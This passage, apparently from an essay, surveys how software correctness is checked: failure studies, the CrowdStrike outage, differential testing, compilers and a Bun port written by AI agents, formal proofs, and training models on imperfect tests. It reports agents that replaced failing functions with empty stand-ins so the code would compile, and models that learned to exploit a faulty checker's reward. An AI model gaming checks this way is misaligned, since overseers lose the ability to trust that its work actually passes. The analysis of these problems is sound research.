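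The delivery company DoorDash built its own benchmark for AI code reviewers, starting from about 1,000 candidate pull requests. The company also uses a language model as the judge, but does not assume the verdicts are correct. When the judge's verdict, developers' feedback and the behaviour of the deployed code conflict, people inspect the evidence and decide whether the reported problem is real. DoorDash then uses their decisions to recalibrate the judge.

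## Failures and unmet requirements in deployed software

DoorDash compares its AI judge with the behaviour of deployed code, which provides evidence that neither test suites nor reviewers can supply in advance. Users enter inputs that nobody thought of, and machines fail partway through a task. Records of the resulting failures show which faults got past every earlier check, and sometimes how easily a test could have caught them.

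### Severe failures in distributed systems

Some of the strongest evidence for ordinary tests comes from such records. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) examined 198 randomly chosen failures that users had reported in Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, MapReduce and Redis. These programs store or process data across many machines, and their developers had already tested them thoroughly. The researchers read the reports, logs, code and repairs for each failure, and reproduced 73 of the failures.

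Forty-eight failures were classed as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost their data or normal access to the system. Developers design these programs to survive the loss of a machine. But in 92% of the catastrophic failures, the program detected an error that need not have been serious but handled it wrongly.

| What went wrong | Share of catastrophic failures | What could have exposed it |
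|---|---|---|
| The program ignored the error or only logged it | 25% | A simple tool or a code review |
| The program shut everything down because its rule for fatal errors was too broad | 8% | A simple tool or a code review |
| The error-handling code was unfinished and marked "TODO" | 2% | A simple tool or a code review |
| The error-handling code was wrong in a way specific to the system | 23% | Any test that ran this code |
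| The developers had not foreseen the situation | 34% | A test of that situation, if somebody had thought of it |
| The cause lay outside error handling | 8% | No single method |

HBase splits a table when it grows too large. In one failure, HBase had already removed the old table's entry when the file system returned an error. The error-handling code only wrote "split failed" to the log, so the data was lost. The developers fixed this by retrying the split. In MapReduce, unfinished error-handling code left jobs hanging after a rare restart, and a user had to log in to each of 4,000 machines to clean up.

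The first four rows add up to 58%. Yuan and colleagues concluded that simple testing of error-handling code could easily have detected this share. For the 23% in the fourth row, a coverage report would have been enough to show where to look, because the faulty code failed whenever it ran. Inozemtseva and Holmes also recommended using coverage this way, to find untested code.

The researchers also wrote Aspirator, a tool that searches source code for the patterns in the first three rows. It reported 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices in nine widely used systems, and the systems' developers fixed or confirmed 143 of these.

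Of the 198 failures, 77% could be reproduced with a unit test, a small automatic test that runs part of a program. Almost all needed no more than three machines, and none depended on particular values in the users' data. Writing more unit tests would not necessarily have caught 77% of the failures, though, because most required several events, usually in a certain order. One in HDFS occurred only if a user uploaded a file, then added to it, and then an operator started another machine. Developers can easily write a test for such a sequence once they know it, but there are far too many possible sequences to try. The 58% figure is less affected by hindsight, because a tester can start from the error-handling code and trigger the error directly.

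Most of these failures would also be fairly easy for a test to recognise. Only 44 of the 198 failures, and one of the 48 catastrophic ones, were incorrect results. The others included crashes, hangs and lost data. But users can report only what they notice, so failure reports probably under-represent wrong results. The study also covers only one type of software.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update that made more than 8 million Windows systems restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes the tests the company had run and why they missed the fault.

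CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors computers for attacks. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. The company can send Falcon new detection rules without changing the program. Each rule checks a fixed list of fields containing information about events on the computer. For each field, the rule contains either a specific pattern or a wildcard, which accepts anything.

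In February 2024, CrowdStrike introduced a new type of rule for attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. The definition of this type listed 21 fields, but the program supplied values for only 20. The mismatch then got through four stages:

| Stage | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated functional tests | 12 fixed test cases ran on all supported versions of Windows, with a wildcard in field 21 every time | Passed |
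| Stress test | A rule that matched any value ran on several operating systems and workloads | Passed |
| First releases | Customers received several rules with a wildcard in field 21 | No crash |
| Validation of the July update | A checking program compared two new rules with the definition, which promised 21 values | Passed |

One of the July rules had a specific pattern in field 21. To apply it, Falcon had to read the 21st value from a list of 20. It read memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed. Every rule in the earlier tests had a wildcard in that field.

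One test with such a rule would have exposed the fault, and CrowdStrike has since added a test for every field of every rule type. It also added a check that compares the two numbers when developers build the program, and a check that stops Falcon from reading past the end of the list. The validation program could not find the mismatch because it assumed that Falcon would supply all 21 values in the definition. CrowdStrike had tried out the first rule of this type in Falcon itself, and it now requires the same for later rules, which it did not do before.

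As in many of the failures that Yuan and colleagues studied, the missing test would have been short and easy to write. CrowdStrike already checked new versions of Falcon with fuzzing, stress tests and deliberately triggered faults, but it had no way of noticing that all of its tests left the same field open.

### Releases in stages

CrowdStrike also concluded that it should release new rules in stages. It now sends each rule to a small group of machines first, watches for crashes, false alarms and slow performance, then extends the release or withdraws the rule. The July update would probably have crashed machines in the first group soon after it arrived, because Falcon applied the faulty rule the next time Windows reported a relevant event.

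In *The Verifiability Gap in Production Engineering*, the engineer Dave Beckett (2026) argues that staged releases are the closest thing to an automatic score for the work of running large systems. Beckett describes them as an approximation because nobody can verify a release in advance. Engineers instead limit how many users a release reaches and compare the results statistically.

Beckett doesn't think this closes the gap, because the right action depends on the state of the system. A change that is safe on an ordinary day can be disastrous during a partial outage. In 2017, an operator at Amazon's cloud storage service S3 used an established command to remove a few servers but mistyped an input. The command removed many more, including some that two other parts of the service needed. Restarting those parts took hours because nobody had restarted them at that scale for years. Beckett offers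 reasoning and examples rather than measurements, but the S3 outage shows that a serious failure can occur without a fault in the program.

### Requirements discovered late

Monitoring for crashes doesn't reveal whether a program's requirements are right. In 1993, the software engineer Robyn Lutz published a study of software errors in the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. According to *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), she examined 87 errors in Voyager and 122 in Galileo that could have had significant or catastrophic effects. The errors arose most often from problems with the requirements.

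Engineers found these errors before launch, when they combined the parts of each spacecraft's software and tested the whole system. The study therefore doesn't cover failures in use. It supports testing in one respect, since tests of a whole system can expose a faulty requirement. Tests of a single part usually can't, because they only check whether the part meets its specification. Coverage doesn't help find a forgotten requirement either, because the code for it is usually missing and a coverage report lists only lines that exist.

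Some requirements for spacecraft software emerge only in flight. In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, Lutz and Mikulski examined how the requirements for seven spacecraft changed after launch in response to unexpected events.

### Experiments on users

Companies with many users can check some requirements automatically with an online controlled experiment, also called an A/B test. Suppose that a website uses the word function to help students revise their essays, and that its developers are considering whether to treat "The" and "the" as the same word:

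1. The developers choose a measure, such as the share of students who replace at least one repeated word.
2. The website randomly assigns each student to the old version or the new one.
3. It records what the students do.
4. A program compares the two groups and calculates whether chance could easily explain the difference.

Random assignment makes the groups similar, on average, in every respect except the change being tested. A difference between them that chance can't easily explain is therefore evidence that the change caused it. Nobody has to specify the right output for any essay, because the experiment measures the effect on students. The experiment is therefore an automatic check of requirements fit, or validation in Boehm's sense, to the extent that the chosen measure reflects what users need.

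Ronny Kohavi and colleagues, who ran controlled experiments at Microsoft, found that most of the ideas they tested did not improve the measure they were meant to improve. Developers normally test a change before showing it to users, so most of these failures were probably in the idea rather than the code. A functional test suite could not have predicted them, because it checks whether a change does what its developers intended, not whether the change will improve the chosen measure.

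An experiment needs far more time than a test suite, and it needs users. If a share *p* of users take the desired action, and the developers want to detect a change of *d* in that share, each group needs about

*n* ≈ 16 *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

users. The factor 16 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no change. If 20% of students replace a word now and the developers hope for 21%, each group needs 16 × 0.2 × 0.8/0.01² = 25,600 students. A website with 1,000 new students a day would need 51 days. To detect a rise of only a tenth of a percentage point, it would need a hundred times as many students, which would take 14 years.

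Half the students also have to use the worse version in the meantime. That may be acceptable for an essay website, but not for aircraft controls.

Experiments can also give wrong results. Suppose developers test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 work and the rest have no effect. They will detect about 80 of the 100 that work, but about 22 of the other 900 will, by chance, also seem to help. More than a fifth of the apparent successes would then have no effect.

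A reliable result can still measure the wrong thing. If the new version lists "the" as an overused word in every essay, students may replace more words and write worse sentences. The measure would improve, but the teacher who asked for the function would be unhappy. AI developers face the same problem if they use user feedback as a reward.

An experiment may also miss effects that appear after it ends and effects on people who do not use the product. Like a test suite, it does not measure how readable the code is. It can compare only versions that somebody has built, so it cannot identify an unmet need that nobody thought to address.

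### Survival of AI-written code

Many studies of AI-written code in real projects use a rougher signal, the history of changes after the code was merged. One measure is survival, the time until somebody changes or deletes a line, and published results on it conflict. Popescu and colleagues found that human-written lines lasted longer than lines from any agent they studied. Xia and Miller found that human and agent code survived for similar lengths of time, but they found more bug fixes in agents' code. An earlier study by Rahman and colleagues found that agents' lines lasted longer.

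In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) examined how much such results depend on the method. They followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 projects until the end of 2025. They varied choices such as how to track a line that moves, whether a formatting change counts, and whether to compare code only within the same project. This produced 88 analyses, 22 for each combination of two groups of agents and two kinds of comparison.

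The result for Devin, an agent that works largely without supervision, depended on how the analysis calculated uncertainty. The table covers the 22 analyses that compared Devin's code with human code across all projects.

| Assumption about the lines | Devin's code lasted longer | No clear difference | Devin's code changed sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lines are independent | 5 | 2 | 15 |
| Lines from the same pull request are related | 0 | 13 | 9 |
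| Lines from the same project are related | 1 | 18 | 3 |

The first assumption is unrealistic because one decision can change many lines. In one project, a developer changed 128 of Devin's lines while correcting the code's style to satisfy an automatic check. In 111 of them, only names, values or formatting changed. An analysis that treats the lines as independent counts this one correction as 128 pieces of evidence against Devin.

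Under the third assumption, which Rahman and colleagues preferred, none of the 22 analyses that compared code within the same project showed a clear difference between Devin's code and human code. But only 31 projects contained both, so these analyses could detect only a difference of about threefold or more.

The results for agents that work under closer human supervision were more consistent. Their code lasted longer than human code in 24 of 44 analyses and changed sooner in only one. This was mostly due to GitHub Copilot, whose lines were about a third less likely to change at any given time than human lines in the same projects.

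The reason for a change is also hard to determine automatically. In their earlier study, Rahman and colleagues sorted changes by keywords in the change descriptions. If the software searched for parts of words, the keyword "auth", which marked preventive maintenance, also matched "Co-authored-by", a label that agents add to their work. This mistake made agents' code appear to need more preventive maintenance than human code (29.7% of changes compared with 18.8%).

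Code survival would be an ambiguous sign of quality even if researchers could measure it perfectly. Developers change good code when they add features, and bad code may survive because nobody uses it or because developers are afraid to change it.

### Output and reverts at one company

A revert undoes an earlier change, so it is a clearer sign of trouble than an ordinary edit. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied reverts at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target for developers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. The data covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

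The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 to 61 lines, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. AI may not account for the whole increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI, adjusted for company-wide trends, and estimated a gain of about 46%.

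The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%.

Reverts nevertheless fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. If the extra code had often broken the product in ways that people noticed quickly, developers would probably have reverted more of it. A stable revert rate is therefore good evidence against changes that cause obvious damage soon after release and are easy to identify and remove.

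The revert rate is a much weaker measure of other faults. CrowdStrike shipped its mismatch between 20 and 21 fields in February, but it caused no crash until July, so a count of reverts in the spring would have missed it. Such a count would also miss a security flaw that no attacker has used yet. Developers may also repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one, especially if other code depends on the old change. And they have no reason to revert working code only because it is hard to maintain, although METR's reviewers often rejected patches for poor quality.

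Growth in output can also make the revert rate look too low. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes in March and 2,000 in April, and in April it reverts 20 of the March changes. Reverts are then 1% of April's changes, although 2% of March's changes were bad. Even if the rate stays flat, the total number of reverts rises with output. He and colleagues estimated that, at the company they studied, the number of reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold. Reverts became a smaller share of changes, but users may still have experienced more failures.

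By the same estimate, each developer's bug-fix pull requests rose 2.6-fold, faster than reverts and faster than new features, which rose 2.1-fold. AI may have helped developers clear a backlog of old bugs, or the new code may have contained more bugs. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same repository. But the researchers had no data on which files each fix changed and no access to the company's bug reports, so they could not trace the fixes to the code that had caused the bugs.

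## Software checked against a reference program or a proof

Automatic checks are most likely to succeed when someone has already defined the correct output. A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, must follow the published definition of its programming language. A program translated into a new language must do what the old version did. In such cases, an existing program can supply the expected output for almost any input. A formal specification allows a proof that covers every input.

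### Csmith and the C compilers

Differential testing gives several programs the same input and examines any difference in their outputs. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, used it on compilers for the language C with a tool called Csmith:

1. Csmith writes a random C program that ends by printing a checksum, a number computed from the final values of the program's variables.
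2. Several compilers translate the program.
3. The test software runs each translation and compares the checksums.
4. If one compiler disagrees with the majority, the researchers cut the program down to a few lines that still show the disagreement, and report the bug.

The program must have only one right checksum, though nobody has to know what it is. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as signed integer overflow, after which a compiler may do anything, and another 52 cases in which a compiler may choose between several results. Compilers could disagree over such a program without any of them having a bug, so Csmith has to avoid all of these cases, and most of its complexity comes from this.

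In three years, the researchers found more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One version of GCC, a widely used free compiler, mistranslated a comparison and treated 1 as greater than 255. Each bug cost less than $1,000 to find, by a rough estimate that includes salaries. Adding 10,000 Csmith programs to GCC's own test suite raised its line coverage only from 75.13% to 75.58%. Many of the bugs were therefore probably in code that the suite already ran.

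After Csmith stopped finding bugs in the compilers GCC and LLVM, other methods still found many. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) explained that every generator has biases that keep it away from parts of the compiler. *Fuzzing Loop Optimizations in Compilers for C++ and Data-Parallel Languages* reports that a later version of their generator, YARPGen, found 122 more bugs. Less tested compilers can be much worse. SemiAnalysis' *Finding miscompiles for fun not profit* describes an engineer who used Codex and Claude to fuzz ptxas, a compiler for Nvidia's chips, and within three days found 40 programs that it mistranslated, though some of these errors probably share a cause.

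### Mistakes that several programs share

Differential testing misses any mistake that all the programs make. Students at two universities wrote the 27 versions that so often failed together in Knight and Leveson's experiment, all working from the same requirements. According to *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), the versions were individually very reliable. Each had passed 200 typical inputs before the main trial, but by the rule of three, that only supports an upper bound of 1.5% on its failure rate.

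Yang and colleagues, by contrast, never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output for a Csmith program. They suggested that most compiler bugs arise in steps that work on an internal form of the program, and that this form differs greatly between compilers. Csmith also avoids the parts of C that leave room for interpretation, and the researchers acknowledged that it is poor at finding departures from the standard. Two teams could still misread a specification in the same way, and testing with Csmith would seldom reveal it.

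Language models have made extra versions easy to produce, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have begun to experiment with them. But different models can make the same mistake. In the LSCBench task about settings reports, all six agents wrote programs that printed the password, so comparing the six reports would have shown no disagreement about it.

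### A C compiler written by agents

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini reports that 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler from scratch, producing 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working version of the Linux kernel for three types of processor.

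The agents had three sources of right answers. Existing compiler test suites contain small programs with known results. Open-source projects such as the database SQLite showed whether the compiler could handle larger programs. Carlini added the third, GCC, when the agents got stuck compiling the Linux kernel. When a kernel doesn't start, it's hard to tell which source file the compiler has mistranslated, so all 16 agents kept hitting the same bug and overwriting each other's fixes. Carlini's new test software compiled most of the files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the selection was fine; if it didn't, the software moved some of those files back to GCC to narrow down the fault. Each agent could then work on a different bug.

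The finished compiler passed 99% of the tests in most of the suites. It did much worse on programs the agents had never seen. Regehr (2026), who co-wrote the program generators Csmith and YARPGen, cites an early trial in which the compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen. Regehr then ran YARPGen, reduced each failing program to a few lines, and had OpenAI's Codex fix the bug. After 11 fixes, testing with about 200,000 more programs from each generator found no mistranslations.

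By the rule of three, a run of 200,000 programs without a failure means that fewer than about 1 in 67,000 programs *of that kind* would fail. Regehr expects more bugs in features of C that the generators don't use. He described the 11 bugs as mistakes someone might make when implementing C without reading the standard closely. In one, the compiler treated many unsigned 32-bit numbers as if they fit the signed range, which ends at about 2.1 billion, so it could divide larger numbers wrongly.

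Other defects were visible without searching for unusual programs. Programs built with the new compiler run more slowly than those built with GCC, even with all of GCC's optimizations switched off. One early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs allows only 32 kilobytes of code, and the new compiler produced more than 60, so it calls GCC for that part. Carlini rated the compiler's source code as reasonable but well below what an expert would write. Near the end of the project, new features frequently broke old ones, and he tried hard to fix several of these problems but didn't fully succeed.

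Carlini wrote none of the compiler himself, but he chose the goal, some of the architecture and the tests. He spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He wrote that the tests had to be nearly perfect because the agents would otherwise solve the wrong problem. He also assigned some agents to remove duplicate code and criticise the design, work that the tests did not reward.

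### The port of Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, and its developers had written most of it in the language Zig. In May 2026, agents running a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translated 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and works for its owner, Anthropic, directed up to 64 agents at a time.

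Sumner had two oracles for checking the Rust version of Bun. The first was Bun's test suite, which is written in TypeScript and runs against the finished program, so it worked for the Rust version unchanged. On Linux it contains 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million checks. The second was the old source code. For each translated file, two other agents looked for differences from the original. Sumner merged the new version when it passed the whole suite on every platform, with no tests skipped or deleted.

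By July, users and developers had nevertheless found 19 faults that the old version did not have. Sumner explains four of them:

| Cause | Effect | When it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Rust removes certain checks from release builds, and one of them contained necessary work | Pages under development failed to reload | In release builds, for some projects |
| The new code rejected a stray last byte that the old code had ignored | Bun crashed | With UTF-16 text of odd length |
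| An agent left a temporary value of 64 where the old code used 2,048 | Bun crashed | In projects with more than 270,272 long file names |
| The new code looked for colour markers after inserting package names instead of before | An extra "r" appeared after a name | In one interactive command |

All four would have been easy to test for, and the old program would have supplied the right answer each time, but the suite didn't create these conditions. The team has since added continuous fuzzing for Bun's parsers, which read source code and data files. The first 100 billion runs led to about 15 fixes.

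The new version also failed one test because it could handle deeper nesting than the old one. The test gave Bun a file with 25,000 nested levels and expected an error message, because the old parser would have run out of memory. The Rust version needs less memory per level and read the file successfully.

The old version was not always right, either. Bun's last Zig release leaked about 3 megabytes of memory each time it bundled a certain project, and its memory use reached 6.7 gigabytes after 2,000 repetitions. A perfectly faithful port would have kept the leak. The developers fixed it after the port, using a better tool for tracing memory, and the new version's memory use levels off at about 0.6 gigabytes.

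Sumner made the decisions that testing could not settle. He judged that crashes and leaks justified a new language, chose to translate everything at once, and kept the old structure so that his team could still maintain the code. When the agents were told to make every part compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins that compiled. Sumner then had the reviewing agents reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. Before merging, he checked that the tests were actually running.

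Anthropic's Claude Code has used the Rust version of Bun since June, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed. Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code, which confirms that Anthropic had shipped the Rust version. This is good evidence that the port works in ordinary use, but Claude Code is only one of the many programs that run on Bun.

### What a machine-checked proof establishes

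A formal proof needs no reference program, but somebody must state in a formal language what the program has to do. A person or an automatic tool then writes a proof that the program does it for every permitted input, and a proof checker examines each step. Rice's theorem does not prevent this, because the checker only has to follow a given proof. In symbols, the result has the form

*A* ⟹ for every input *x*: if Pre(*x*), then Post(*x*, *P*(*x*)).

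*P* is the program, Pre describes the permitted inputs, and Post describes the required output. *A* stands for all the proof's assumptions, such as a working processor.

Suppose that a programmer wants to prove a sorting function correct, and specifies that no number in the output may be greater than a later one:

for all positions *i* < *j*: out[*i*] ≤ out[*j*].

This function meets the specification:

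```python
def sort(numbers):
    return []
```

An empty list has no two positions, so nothing in it can be out of order. The proof is valid for every input, and a checker would rightly accept it. The programmer forgot to require that the output be a rearrangement of the input, meaning that every value *v* occurs equally often in both:

for all *v*: count(*v*, out) = count(*v*, in).

One test with the numbers 3, 1 and 2 would have exposed the omission. Tests are therefore useful even for proved programs, because a concrete example can reveal that the specification doesn't match what its author meant.

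The two conditions together fully define the sorted list, but they don't limit the running time. A function that tries every possible order until it finds a sorted one satisfies both. For 20 different numbers, it might have to try 20! (about 2.4 × 10¹⁸) orders.

### seL4 and CompCert

Two projects showed that proofs can cover practical software. Klein and colleagues proved seL4, a small operating-system kernel, correct in 2009. Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed CompCert, an optimizing C compiler with a correctness proof.

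| | seL4 | CompCert |
|---|---|---|
| What the team proved | The kernel's C code does only what a formal description of the kernel allows | The machine code behaves as the C program prescribes, for the steps that the proof covers |
| What the proof originally assumed | A correct compiler, processor, start-up code and hand-written assembly code | Correct formal descriptions of C and the processor, and correct unproved steps such as reading the source file |
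| Work | About 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C | About three person-years by 2009 |

At seL4's rate, one person would prove about 435 lines of code a year. That can be worthwhile for a kernel that everything else depends on, but proving Bun's 535,496 lines would take more than 1,200 person-years.

Yang and colleagues tested CompCert with Csmith, which gives an unusually direct comparison of proved and unproved code. The wrong translations they found all came from outside the proved steps. Six were in the part that first reads and interprets C, and Leroy's team then extended the proof to cover more of it. Two others came from the formal description of one processor, which omitted the fact that a certain instruction can hold only a 16-bit number. They found no bugs in CompCert's optimizing steps, though they found some in those of every other compiler they tested. By early 2011, after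 six years of processor time, they had found no wrong translations by CompCert's development version.

### Bugs in verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several machines. Each system had a machine-checked proof. Finding the bugs took more than eight months of reading code and testing.

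| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| The specification | 2 |
| The tools that check the proof and build the program | 3 |
| The unproved layer between the program and the operating system | 11 |
| The proved protocols | 0 |

Most of the bugs came from false assumptions, the *A* in the formula. Verdi's server relied on the operating system to always deliver a client's request in one piece, and crashed when only part of it arrived. Chapar relied on the network never to duplicate a message. If one arrived twice, an old value could overwrite a newer one. Three of Verdi's eight bugs were in its recovery from crashes and errors, the kind of code behind most of the catastrophic failures that Yuan and colleagues examined.

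The specifications could also be too weak, like the one for the sorting function. IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, so a duplicated message could make it repeat a request without violating the proof. A fault in one of IronFleet's tools was potentially worse, because it could make the tool approve incorrect programs.

The researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols, although they looked for them specifically and found many reports of such bugs in mature unverified systems. This is strong evidence that proof prevents protocol bugs, but it comes from only three prototypes. The proofs also left much less to search. The faulty specifications, tools and connecting layers usually came to a few hundred lines, and a set of tests aimed at them detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

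### Proofs written by AI

Language models could reduce the work of writing proofs. They have an advantage here that they lack with ordinary tests, since a wrong proof does not pass a proof checker by looking convincing. Bursuc and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave models formal specifications and asked for a program together with a proof. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus use automatic solvers that fill in many steps, while Lean proofs usually have to spell out more of them. The tasks also differed between the languages, so the percentages don't reflect only differences between the languages themselves.

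On an older set of Dafny programs, for which models had to write only the proof, the best success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. Models have improved since, so these figures probably understate what they can do in late 2026.

The benchmark supplied the specifications, and most of its tasks were small. For a whole application, somebody would have to write formal requirements for thousands of functions and how they work together. A model can draft those too, but a checker can't verify that they match what users need. If a model wrote both the weak sorting specification and the function that returns an empty list, the function would pass every automatic check.

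### Type checkers

Many programmers already use a modest form of proof every day. A type states what kind of value a variable or function may hold, and a type checker proves, without running the program, that the code respects it. The word function could begin like this:

```python
def repeated(words: list[str]) -> list[str]:
```

A checker can then confirm that the function returns a list of text for every possible list of words, which no finite number of tests could establish. But the faulty version that returns "tea" twice has the same type as the correct one.

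Gao and colleagues (2017), in *To Type or Not to Type*, measured how many bugs type checkers catch. They took 400 bugs that developers had fixed in public JavaScript projects, restored the code to its state before each fix, and added types to the relevant parts. The checkers Flow and TypeScript each detected 15% of the bugs. JavaScript has no built-in type checker, so these bugs had got past only whatever tests and reviews the projects used. The figure excludes mistakes that a checker would have caught while the programmer was still writing the code, and a larger share of those may be simple mix-ups of types.

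Stricter type systems can rule out more errors. Rust's checker tracks which part of a program is responsible for each piece of memory, and it rejects ordinary Rust code that uses memory after releasing it or releases it twice. According to Sumner, these errors and failures to release memory accounted for a large share of the crashes and leaks he had been fixing in Bun.

The guarantee ends where Rust calls code in other languages. In one case, an agent's translation passed memory to a C library that would need it later, but Rust released the memory immediately. The library would then have used the released memory and released it again. The code compiled without errors because the checker can't check what the C library does. A second agent, given only the changed lines and told to assume they were wrong, found the mistake before the merge. About 4% of Bun's Rust code is in blocks marked `unsafe`,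 where programmers must do part of the memory checking themselves.

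## What happens when models are trained on test results

When an agent ports a program, the old version can supply the right output for almost any input. But most coding tasks used in training have only a test suite, so rewards depend on the suite's results. Errors in the tests distort benchmark scores, and in training they also make the model more likely to write whatever code the tests accept.

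### The value of a pass

Suppose that a share *p* of a model's attempts at a task are right. The tests accept a wrong attempt with probability *a* and reject a right one with probability *b*. Right attempts that pass then make up *p*(1 − *b*) of all attempts, and wrong attempts that pass make up (1 − *p*)*a*. The share of rewarded attempts that are right is

*p*(1 − *b*) / (*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*).

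With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.05, 1,000 attempts would on average give these results:

| Share of attempts that are right | Right attempts rewarded | Wrong attempts rewarded | Share of rewarded attempts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 90% |
| 20% | 190 | 80 | 70% |
| 2% | 19 | 98 | 16% |

The tests are equally accurate in every row, but a passing result is less reliable on harder tasks because there are more wrong attempts that could pass. In practice, *a* also depends on the model. It reached 0.39 for the strongest model in the SWE-ABS data, which would lower the figure in the middle row from 70% to 38%.

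Even in the bottom row, though, the model can still learn the right thing. The training software subtracts the average reward, which is 0.117 there. A right attempt earns 0.95 on average, which is 0.833 above the average, while a wrong one earns 0.1, which is 0.017 below it. Training therefore makes right programs more likely, although 84% of the rewarded ones are wrong. The difference between the two is always

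(1 − *b*) − *a* = 1 − *a* − *b*.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed a simplified model of training and found that accuracy rises if this number is positive, stays the same if it is zero and falls if it is negative. They saw the same threshold when they corrupted the rewards of a small model learning to write Python. On this account, errors in the tests mostly slow learning. But training can't teach the model to solve a task it never gets right by chance, because there is then no correct attempt to reward.

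### Random and repeated mistakes

The analysis assumes that every wrong attempt has the same chance of passing. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, introduced random errors of this kind while training a model on small Python tasks. They reversed all the test results for a random share of the groups of attempts. A reversed group pushes the model in exactly the wrong direction, so reversing 20% of groups means one step back for every four forward.

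With 20% of groups reversed, the model's average score on separate problems was within one percentage point of the 89% it reached with correct results. With 30% reversed, it was two points lower, and with 40% it fell substantially. The margins of error were wider than the smaller differences, so the loss at 20% could have been almost three points.

Real test suites make a different kind of error, because a suite that accepts a wrong program accepts it every time. If the 98 wrong attempts that pass in the bottom row of the table all contain the same mistake, each earns 1, which is 0.883 above the average. Right attempts are only 0.833 above it on average, because the tests sometimes reject them. Training then reinforces the mistake slightly more than the right answer, and the mistake is already five times as common. The triple "tea" fault in the word function is a mistake of this kind, since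 the three original tests never catch it.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested how much harm such mistakes do by training the same small model on the same 250 Python tasks with two sets of tests. The original set had about three tests per task, and the newer set had about 105. The weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. On new tasks, however, the model trained on the stronger tests was only 0.20 points better, and Zhang could rule out an advantage of more than 0.75 points with 95% confidence.

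About half of the accepted programs that failed the newer tests were actually wrong. The model had made the same mistakes before training, and they did not become more common even when Zhang doubled the training length. So weak tests made the training results look better than they were but did little measurable harm to the model. The models in this experiment had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and Zhang makes no claim about larger ones.

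Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that the harm from a faulty checker depends less on how often it errs than on whether the model can find the error and reproduce it. In one study of arithmetic tasks, researchers deliberately made the checker reward the word "python". The model's accuracy was 85.6% after training with a clean checker and 0.6% after training with this one. In the same study, the model did not learn to exploit a fault that worked only half the time.

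### Repairing the tests before training

Trainers can add tests to reduce false accepts, but some of the new tests will reject correct programs. On one problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), added tests cut the share of wrong solutions that passed from 20.28% to 3.00%, but also cut the share of supposedly correct solutions that passed from 100% to 80.52%. If a model gets such a problem right 2% of the time, then by the formula above, the added tests raise the share of rewards that go to correct programs from 9% to 35%.

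By Rad and colleagues' measure, the same change is a slight loss, since 1 − *a* − *b* falls from 0.80 to 0.78. Whether the new tests help therefore depends on the kind of mistakes the model makes. If wrong programs pass at random, the old tests were about as good, but if the model can learn a particular wrong program that always passes, rejecting that program matters more. Manual inspection suggested that the original tests had missed many subtleties of the problem, so some of the rejected solutions may have been wrong.

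The Chinese company Xiaomi describes a more systematic check in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), its report on a family of models for coding and other tasks. An agent attempts each coding task four times. A second agent reads the task, the tests, the reference patch and all four attempts, and decides for itself which attempts are right. If its judgement differs from the test result, Xiaomi marks the task for review. Xiaomi also reruns the tests eight times and requires the same result each time.

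### Rates of reward hacking

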